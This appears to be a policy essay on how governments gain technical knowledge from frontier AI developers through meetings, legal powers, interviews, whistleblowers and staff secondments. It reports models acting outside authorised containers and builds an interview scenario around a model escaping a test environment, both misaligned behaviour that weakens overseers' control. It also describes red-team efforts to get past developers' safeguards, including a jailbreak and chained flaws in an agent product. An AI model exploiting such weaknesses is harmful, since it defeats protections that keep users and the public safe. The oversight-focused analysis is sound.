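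Engineers treat the claim that a model has crossed such a threshold as a hypothesis, which each test result makes more or less likely. A lawyer will read the threshold as a condition in a promise and ask when the model met it, who decided that, and what the company then had to do. When METR wrote that it did not "believe" Sol met the threshold, its own measurement had failed. The statement was an honest expert opinion, but a lawyer could easily take it as clearance. The company also writes the threshold's definition and can change it, unlike the text of the AI Act.

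Capability thresholds are closer to what officials want to know, but compute thresholds are easier to use because they are cruder. Officials would do best to use compute thresholds to decide which companies to question and capability thresholds to decide what to ask.

Officials had no comparable category for jailbreaks when they needed one. ITPro reports that Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a system for judging how severe jailbreaks are. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a framework might have prevented the export controls. That is plausible, but these companies sell AI models or services, so officials should help set the threshold for each severity level.

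### From technical staff to decision makers

When a government's technical staff understand a model, they still have to reach the people who decide what to do about it. In 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, mostly did not reach those people.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for all foreign nationals worldwide. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). The finding that prompted the order came from a researcher at Amazon, not the government's testers, and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

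The Commerce Department's own centre had apparently tested the model only days earlier. Transformer reports that the centre's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do, but that the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence. The Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director were among those who weighed in when the White House first responded. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. The centre was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then accepted the release of GPT-5.6.

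The government relaxed the restriction on Mythos after two weeks and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked closely with Anthropic over those two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). It would have been better to do more of that analysis before the order.

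Better technical advice might have changed nothing. Hoefer points out that the government has not published its letter and that most accounts of the episode are second-hand. According to one single-source report, officials were partly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the report is right, testing how serious the jailbreak was would not have settled the matter. In Carlile's terms, the centre could have translated its findings perfectly and still not resolved a disagreement about interests.

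In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. The centre went on testing models and advising agencies privately. A detailed account of how well a model can hack might help an attacker, so there are reasons to keep some results secret. But the halt meant that nobody outside government could compare what the testers had found with what officials then did. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had not published that either.

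Frequent changes of leadership made it harder for the centre to be heard. The White House removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent agency, then became acting director while keeping his existing job. In October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The leaders listed in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* include the director of national intelligence and a senior Pentagon official, but no one from the centre.

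The administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. In November AP reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

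Some people told AP that this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Both could be right. The arrangement addresses what went wrong in June, when the people who had tested the model were far from the people who decided. But staff will find it harder to deliver an unwelcome result to a superior who has already taken a position, and while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether they did. AP found no case of an altered finding. The closer link would be much easier to defend if the centre could publish again, even with sensitive details removed.

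The British institute has had close links to decision makers without the same upheaval. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so someone who knows the test results can tell the prime minister about them directly. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

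How much difference this makes is less clear. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. That suggests the institute tests well and has good relations with the companies, but it does not show that ministers acted on the results. The British government has not publicly faced a decision like the one on Fable. The arrangement also depends on Leung staying in both roles.

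### What a good broker does, and the power it brings

A broker carries knowledge between groups and can talk to each in terms it understands. In the Fable decision, a broker would have asked Amazon's researchers exactly what they got the model to do, and asked the centre's testers whether older models could do it too. The broker would then have told the decision makers that Fable had a jailbreak, how much an attacker would gain from it compared with models already on sale, and how sure the testers were.

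A broker also has to translate in the other direction. A lawyer might think that an order about foreign nationals would not affect American customers, but an engineer at Anthropic would have known at once that the company could obey it only by switching the models off. The public record does not show whether anyone explained this to officials before they sent the letter. In both directions, a good broker passes on the conditions attached to a statement, reports disagreement among the experts, and takes the decision makers' questions back to them instead of guessing the answers.

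The objection to relying on brokers is that they gain power by choosing what to pass on. An adviser who mentions only the 11-hour estimate for Sol, or only the 270-hour one, has largely made the decision for the minister, who may never learn that there were other estimates. The choice of category can have the same effect. doc.surf's *boundary object* summarises the work of Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports and argued that whoever creates a boundary object always, to some degree, imposes their own group's dominance. Brokers may also have their own interests. Jassy, who told the government about the jailbreak, runs a company that invests in Anthropic and also sells AI models.

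In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes advisers who argue for one course of action from those who set out the range of options and leave the choice to the people responsible for it. The second approach is a good rule, but these advisers still have power because they decide which options to include and how to describe them.

Decision makers cannot read every evaluation, so they will depend on brokers, but they can make it easier to check what those brokers select. They can hear from more than one broker, preferably from different organisations, and occasionally speak to the person who ran the test. They can also have advisers record what they passed on and what they left out. METR did something close to this when it published all three estimates for Sol along with its reasons for trusting none of them. A government that will not publish its assessments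 could still keep such a record and show it to a committee of legislators.

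## Meetings, briefings and interviews

A broker can pass on only what a developer's staff have told her, and what they tell her depends partly on the kind of meeting. In a consultation meeting, officials ask companies what they think of a planned rule or test. In a technical working session, government and company engineers work on the same problem. In an incident briefing, a company tells officials about something that has gone wrong. In a formal interview, an investigator questions a particular person and records the answers.

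| Contact | Who sets the agenda | Who usually attends | What follows a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation meeting | Officials | Executives, policy staff, lawyers | Mostly loss of trust |
| Technical working session | Both sides | Engineers and testers | The next test may expose it |
| Incident briefing | The company, at first | Managers, security staff, lawyers | A penalty, if a legal reporting duty applies |
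| Formal interview | The investigator | One employee, often with a lawyer | Depends on the law the investigator is using |

US law is stricter than it appears in the table, because lying to federal officials about a material fact can be a crime, even in a voluntary meeting. But nobody at such a meeting has to disclose what the officials don't think to ask about.

### Consultation on the EU's Code of Practice

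The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting and invited anyone with an interest to take part. Nearly a thousand participants joined, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on them, and finished the code in July 2025. The companies that would have to follow the code also had separate workshops with the experts.

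Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave large developers privileged access. Other participants had far fewer chances to question the drafters directly. The AI Office said the code was mainly meant for developers, and it promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants.

The separate workshops made sense as a way of learning. People who run evaluations could tell the drafters whether a proposed test was feasible, and they probably would not have done so in detail before a thousand listeners. But a company can call a commitment unworkable when it is merely expensive, and a drafter who has never run an evaluation cannot easily tell the difference, though a private evaluator in the same room could have. The complaint also does not show how much the workshops changed the code. That would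 require comparing the changes between drafts with what each group had asked for. Access did not persuade every company to sign the finished code, and Meta refused.

### Private talks in Washington

Outsiders can check much less about the White House's talks with developers in the summer of 2026. In June President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Gold (2026) reports in *White House to meet with top AI companies* that major developers worked closely with the White House to draft the order and the framework. The details would stay private, and the government would classify many of the standards.

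Sam Altman visited the White House in late July to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming products, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, met policymakers in Washington the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. His plan resembles one from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, which does not report that either man got the idea from the other. The White House then invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a meeting on 4 August.

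Talks like these can give officials the advance warning they need. A chief executive may tell a few officials about next season's products but would never do so at a public hearing. However, it was unclear who would receive the information. The day before the August meeting, people at the companies told Gold that the administration had not designated anyone in the White House to lead its contact with them, and nobody outside knew which agency would run the reviews. OpenAI asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's specialists a central role in the testing. The request was sensible because those specialists were the officials most able to question what the companies told them, though a company that wants one predictable reviewer also has its own reasons to make it.

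Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators wrote to Trump on the day of the meeting, objecting to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models. Some secrecy is justified, because companies will not discuss unreleased models if competitors can find out, and a published test is easier to prepare for. But without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot judge whether it reflects what officials learned from the companies or what the companies wanted.

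A government can publish what a meeting decided without publishing what the companies revealed. The White House did this later in the year, after meeting the six companies that had signed its voluntary accord on AI safety. According to the White House statement, reported in Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, each company had until the end of December 2026 to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor, and another month to put minimum standards for internal controls in place.

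### Working sessions between engineers

The British government has tried to make technical exchange routine by signing memoranda with developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2025, commits the two sides to "collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks". The collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute.

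DSIT's December *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is worded more firmly. Google DeepMind "will deepen" its work with the institute by exchanging information about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The company will also give the institute priority access to its frontier models. Writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) say the partnership now extends from testing to joint research, including on how to monitor a model's reasoning.

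Neither memorandum is legally binding, and neither specifies how often engineers will meet, which staff will attend or what happens if a company stops cooperating. The one with Google DeepMind lasts 36 months. Both also cover business the government wants. OpenAI may help with British data centres, and Google DeepMind may lend engineers to government departments. The Google DeepMind memorandum rules out any advantage for the company in public procurement, but a department that hopes for a company's investment still has a reason not to press its engineers too hard.

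Joint testing of safeguards in 2025 gives a better idea of what people learn in working sessions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the British institute began in May to look for ways past the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor what users do. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again.

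OpenAI learned where its safeguards failed. Some faults were in how it had configured the whole product, so testing only the model would have missed them. The institute learned how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a method that worked generally, and they set off so many warnings while developing it that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

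The American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. Its staff found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If the testers had written their report after the first look, the government would have known about the flaws but underestimated how serious they were.

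Anthropic worked with both institutes in much the same way. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact during critical phases and frequent, detailed technical discussions. Anthropic gave the testers the design of its safeguards and a record of known weaknesses so that they would not be "searching blindly". After one finding, it redesigned the safeguard instead of just fixing the individual fault.

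The companies wrote these accounts, and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the purpose of the work and the access but adds little else. The accounts also cover what the companies fixed in much more detail than what officials understood afterwards. Both sides wanted the same thing in this work, because a developer would like to know how criminals could get past its safeguards. It has less reason to help officials find out that it should postpone a release.

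Voluntary access can also end without much warning. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute had never missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that the institute can still find problems after release, but too late for the company to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

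British access became uncertain partly because of the US government. According to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit, the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities considered them secure, but reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A firmer memorandum with a developer would not have removed the uncertainty, because the developer's own government could still intervene.

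### Incident briefings

On 31 July 2026, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately about that month's hacking incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express. The officials were still in contact with both companies and had not decided whether to follow up formally.

More than three months later, the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, and which models were responsible.

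The companies briefed the Commission promptly, but it did not get a full picture because each company described only the incidents it had noticed and thought worth reporting. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An official at a briefing should ask how the company found out about an incident, and whether it would have found out if the model's behavior had been harder to detect. An engineer who runs the monitoring can answer these questions far better than an executive.

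The Commission may also have no legal right to answers until a test has gone wrong. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules apply to a model in testing only if it leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. On that reading, officials would depend on the company's goodwill to learn that a model had nearly left the test environment.

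US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about its incidents and received a reply two weeks later. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for or addressed how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. In a live briefing, he could have noticed the omissions and asked again at once. Anthropic's staff might still have declined to answer, but he would have found that out within minutes instead of waiting more than three weeks.

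### What the EU can compel

Paragraph 2 of the AI Act's *Article 91* (European Commission text) allows the AI Office to "initiate a structured dialogue" with a developer before sending it a request for information. *Article 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu copy) has a similar provision that applies before the Commission requests access to a model, and the subjects of that dialogue include the company's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risk. Neither article requires the AI Office to hold the dialogue or the company to send engineers.

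Officials have to name the information they seek in a formal request, so the dialogue is useful mainly for finding out which records exist and what the company's staff call them. Officials should then put anything important into the request. Under Article 91, fines apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied in answer to a formal request, but the article sets no fines for what someone says in the dialogue.

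Developers have some reason to talk to regulators. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received formal requests in August 2026 after they had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance dialogues. Under the Commission's detailed procedures, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

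The same regulation gives the Commission broad access to models. Under Article 2(2), access may include the source code, the trained model and the computers that run it. It may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and can go further. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the company must not impose constraints that materially impede it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the detail in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The Act mentions only software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so companies might otherwise have contested other kinds of access in court.

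The part of the AI Act on supervising developers of general-purpose models gives the Commission no express power to interview their staff, and the implementing regulation does not add one. When the Commission requests information under Article 91, the company's legal representatives or its lawyers supply it, so the engineer who ran a test may never see the question. The Act has separate rules for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, but powers to investigate those systems would not settle whether officials can question staff about the model. The Commission's evaluators could therefore have access to a model but not to the employees who know how to test it.

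Two older EU laws do provide for interviews. Article 68 of the Digital Services Act applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. It lets the Commission interview anyone who consents about a suspected infringement and record the conversation. Article 19 of Regulation 1/2003 gives it a similar power in competition cases. Neither article lets the Commission compel an engineer to talk or sets a penalty for a false answer. The Commission has stronger powers during inspections, when officials can ask staff at the company's premises for explanations and the company can be fined for misleading ones.

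Copying Article 68 into the AI Act would therefore achieve less than it might seem. It would give interviews a clear legal basis and a record that the Commission could use as evidence, but it would also make some conversations more guarded, because people speak more carefully on the record. In a case brought by the chip maker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the Commission must record any interview it holds to collect information about a competition investigation, however informal. Officials who want to understand how evaluations work, and don't yet suspect anyone of wrongdoing, would usually do better with an unrecorded conversation. The missing power matters more once they suspect a company, because the company can then decline to make the right engineer available.

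### How to interview an engineer

An official who wants to know how a company keeps its test environments secure will learn more by asking about one decision. A general question will probably get her the company's policy. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor describe a way to ask about decisions in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989), which grew out of interviews with fire commanders. The commander describes a difficult incident and works out a timeline with the interviewer. They then go through it again while the interviewer asks what he noticed at each point, what he expected to happen and what would have changed his mind. People interviewed this way mention details that they leave out of a general account.

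Asking which options the team rejected is useful because the reasons usually reveal a drawback or risk that the final report omits. But Klein found that experienced commanders often recognised a situation and acted without comparing options. So an engineer who says she considered nothing else may be telling the truth, and if an official presses her for alternatives, she may make some up.

People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as the reason. Officials should therefore compare what an engineer remembers with what she and her colleagues wrote at the time.

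Research on expert elicitation, the practice of collecting experts' judgements in a systematic way, is most useful when officials want an estimate. It supports three habits:

- **Ask for numbers.** Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation*, describes members of an advisory board to the US Environmental Protection Agency who used "likely" so differently that the lowest probabilities they attached to it varied by a factor of about 10,000.
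- **Ask for a range before asking how sure the expert is.** Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, had health experts and ecologists give a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and then their confidence in the range. Ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time did so about 68% of the time. That is still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies.
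- **Question people separately first.** In the method that Hemming and colleagues (2018) describe in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them privately. The first round shows where they disagreed before the most senior person spoke.

These studies involved subjects such as disease rates and wildlife, and the experts had little reason to slant their answers. A developer's employee may own shares in the company and have a lawyer present, so better questions will do more to reduce honest errors than to reduce evasion.

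Suppose that a model has escaped from a test environment, and an official is interviewing the engineer who approved the test. These questions would take about an hour:

1. On the day you approved the test, what did you look at before you said yes? This gets at the standard she used, which may differ from the written one.
2. Did you consider any other set-up, and what put you off it? "No" is an acceptable answer.
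3. What would have made you wait another day? If she can't think of anything, the approval was probably a formality.
4. When did you first see something odd, and what did you think it was then? The word "then" matters, because she now knows how the story ended.
5. Who was uneasy, and what did they want to do? This also tells the official whom to interview next.
6. If you ran the same test another 100 times, how often would a model get out? Give me the lowest plausible number, the highest and your best guess, and tell me how sure you are that the true number is in that range.
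7. Which log or message from that day would show me this?

The official then reads the log and puts the same questions to the engineer who watched the test, if possible before she has compared notes with the person interviewed earlier. The engineer might recall noticing something at noon when the log contains an alert from nine in the morning. She could still be telling the truth, since her team may get hundreds of alerts a day and ignore nearly all of them. The discrepancy is a reason to ask how the team decides which alerts to read.

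### Contact the employer does not arrange

In most of these meetings the employer decides who attends, or at least knows who did. Whistleblower channels let staff reach officials without the employer's knowledge. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report anonymously and answer the office's follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It prohibits employers from dismissing or otherwise punishing people who report what they learned at work, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true.

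California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

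The Californian law and the European directive each leave out people whom officials would want to hear from. The Californian law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees something alarming while training a model may not qualify, and a contractor does not. More general state law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries an engineer may be legal. The European directive covers more kinds of worker, but many of the relevant engineers live in California, where a European court would struggle to enforce an order to reinstate them. The Californian law also does not list the AI Office as a recipient of reports, so an engineer in San Francisco who reports to that office may have little protection under either law.

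A whistleblower may be mistaken, or have seen only part of what happened, so officials need to check the report against records and other people's accounts. This is harder when they have to protect the whistleblower's identity. If only four people knew about a test, a precise question to the company can reveal who talked. Officials can reduce this risk by asking for a wider set of records that includes the one they want. If a whistleblower reports that a particular log exists, the AI Office can formally demand it, so the whistleblower doesn't have to copy or hand over anything.

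## Hiring and seconding developers' staff

An engineer who moves from a developer to the government can help officials with problems as they come up, until her knowledge goes out of date, whereas a whistleblower usually tells them about only one. Governments can hire her permanently or borrow her on secondment, a temporary posting after which she returns to the company. They can also send one of their own officials to work at the developer, or have an outsider advise them a few days a month.

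| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | What the person may disclose | How long the knowledge stays current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire | The government | The government | General skill, but not the old employer's secrets | Months for facts, longer for skill |
| Secondment into government | The developer, the government or both | The government | The same, unless the developer agrees to more | Fresh on arrival, and lost when she leaves |
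| Official seconded to a developer | Usually the government | The developer, day to day | Whatever the developer's agreement allows | Fresh when the official comes back |
| Part-time advice | The government, or nobody | Mostly the adviser | Whatever her main employer allows | As long as she keeps her main job |

The law limits what developers' former staff can tell a regulator. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the English Court of Appeal held that a former employee must keep trade secrets but may use the skill and general knowledge he gained in the job. American law is similar. A tester who moves to a government institute may therefore use her sense of when a score looks too good, but she normally may not reveal the scores of her old company's unreleased model. US law makes an exception for someone who reports a suspected violation of the law to an official in confidence, but not for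 someone who only wants to teach her new colleagues.

Hiring developers' staff mostly helps a regulator understand frontier AI practice, and the regulator still has to get facts about particular models from the developer. A new recruit also knows roughly what her old company plans to do in the next six months. She usually can't disclose those plans, but nobody can stop them from influencing which questions she asks.

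A developer's employee seconded to government also takes knowledge back to her company. If she helps design a government test, she returns to a company that will have to take it. An official seconded to a developer learns the work by doing it, which meetings can't teach, but she signs a confidentiality agreement with a company she may later have to oversee. Unlike an inspector, she also does the company's work while she is there.

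### The legal routes

The British civil service has formal secondment schemes. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, gives the example of finance professionals who temporarily join government departments. The secondee remains her company's employee, the department usually reimburses some or all of her pay, and she has to declare her interests and follow the civil service's code of conduct. The British government's 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind already allows for the company to lend engineers to departments. The engineers could join the AI Security Institute in the same way, but they would then be testing their own employer's models or its rivals'.

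In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some other nonprofits. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The agency and the home employer agree how to split the salary, and federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the borrowed person. Companies are not eligible, so the American centre could use the act to borrow a professor who studies evaluations but not an engineer who runs them at OpenAI.

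The Pentagon has a broader power, which lets it both borrow staff from companies and lend them its own. A company keeps paying the employee it lends and may not charge the government for the cost. The employee may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to her company. An official who goes to a company must afterwards serve the government for twice as long as she was away, so that the government benefits from what she learned. The American centre can't use this power because the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

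The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025, comes closer to a general route. It aims to place about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. Companies that signed up as partners, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, can nominate experienced managers to take leave and serve as federal employees. The programme's main purpose is to improve the government's own software, so its recruits may not work on overseeing developers.

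The European Commission has long used seconded national experts, who come from public administrations in the member states. Their home administrations keep paying their salaries, and the Commission adds an allowance. The rules allow secondment from other kinds of employer only in exceptional cases, and a commercial developer would not normally qualify. The AI Office can therefore borrow a tester from a national agency, but if it wants someone who has worked at a developer, it has to hire them.

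Part-time advisory roles face fewer obstacles, and governments have filled some with senior executives. In June 2025 the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, part-time officers in its reserve. They kept their company jobs and were to advise the army on adopting technology, which is quite different from oversight.

American law also allows for special government employees, who may serve for up to 130 days in a year and keep outside work. David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, was one. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that he didn't serve his 130 days consecutively and that his term ended in March. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.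 According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Trump has since commissioned a report on AI's risks from that council. Zuckerberg has access to current knowledge, but he is also helping to advise the president on the risks of his own company's products.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel can therefore warn the office about a dangerous model without raising doubts about its loyalties, but its members will usually know less than Meta's engineers about what is coming next.

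### The British institute's recruits

Permanent hiring has the longest record with frontier developers, mostly because of the AI Security Institute. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor who had been a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, now the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, where she had led governance work. Ministers therefore had people at the institute who already knew how developers plan tests and how their staff discuss the results.

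The institute could not match what such people earned before. Its advertisements for research staff in 2024 and 2025 offered between about £65,000 and £145,000, much of it a special allowance on top of normal civil service pay. Anthropic was advertising similar jobs in San Francisco at salaries starting from around $300,000, before shares. Some people presumably accepted the large pay cut because the institute's testers see models from several rival developers, while a developer's staff mostly see their own.

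Security clearance is the other constraint. Every recruit needs basic checks, and many posts need more. The level that gives regular access to secret material normally requires about five years of residence in Britain, which excludes many researchers who recently moved there to work for a developer. Checks can also take months, and if a recruit waits half a year for full access, some of her knowledge of current frontier practice will be out of date.

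Leung and Irving both left their companies before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before it answers. What they learned there about particular models is long out of date. However, the institute's weekly sessions with OpenAI and daily contact with Anthropic during joint testing have given its staff much newer knowledge. Hiring and direct contact work best together, because former employees know what to ask and the answers keep their knowledge current.

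### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the American centre tried to put Collin Burns, a researcher from a developer, in charge. Burns had worked at OpenAI, where he was the lead author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of whether a weaker AI model can usefully supervise a stronger one. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites his LinkedIn profile, which listed him on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. He gave up his Anthropic equity to take the government job, and lost the job four days after starting.

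Accounts differ on why Burns lost the post. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that unnamed officials told reporters nobody had informed them of the appointment. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve. These accounts could all be partly true, since one office may have appointed him before another had agreed.

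None of them says that Burns did anything wrong or that he still had a financial interest in Anthropic. The problem was that he had worked there. Goldman reports that the administration had labelled Anthropic a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. She adds that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden officials may have worsened its relations with Trump's technology advisers. If so, those hires made it harder for someone from Anthropic to join the government.

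There were reasonable, nonpolitical concerns about Burns. He had former colleagues at Anthropic and might have wanted to go back. OpenAI and Google might also have hesitated to show unreleased models to someone who had worked for a competitor weeks earlier. The usual American remedy is recusal, in which the official stays out of matters involving a former employer, normally for a year.

Recusal would have kept Burns out of the centre's most important test of the year, which came in June when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Having just come from Anthropic, he would probably have known better than anyone in Washington how serious the jailbreak was.

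The Commerce Department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. Before that, he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. Arvind Raman, who took over temporarily in July, had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both men had run scientific organisations, which Burns apparently had not. Neither had recent knowledge of a developer's work, so the centre had to get it from its staff. Associated Press reports that some of them have left too.

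The Burns case will probably affect other researchers considering government jobs. They now know that they could give up their shares and lose the post within a week over something that was already on their CV. A government that wants to recruit them should get agreement from every office that could object before they resign from the developer.

### From government to developers

People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the American centre's first director, stepped down soon after Trump took office in 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (February 2026) reported that Chris Liddell had joined the company's board. Liddell was a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, where he helped oversee technology and regulatory policy.

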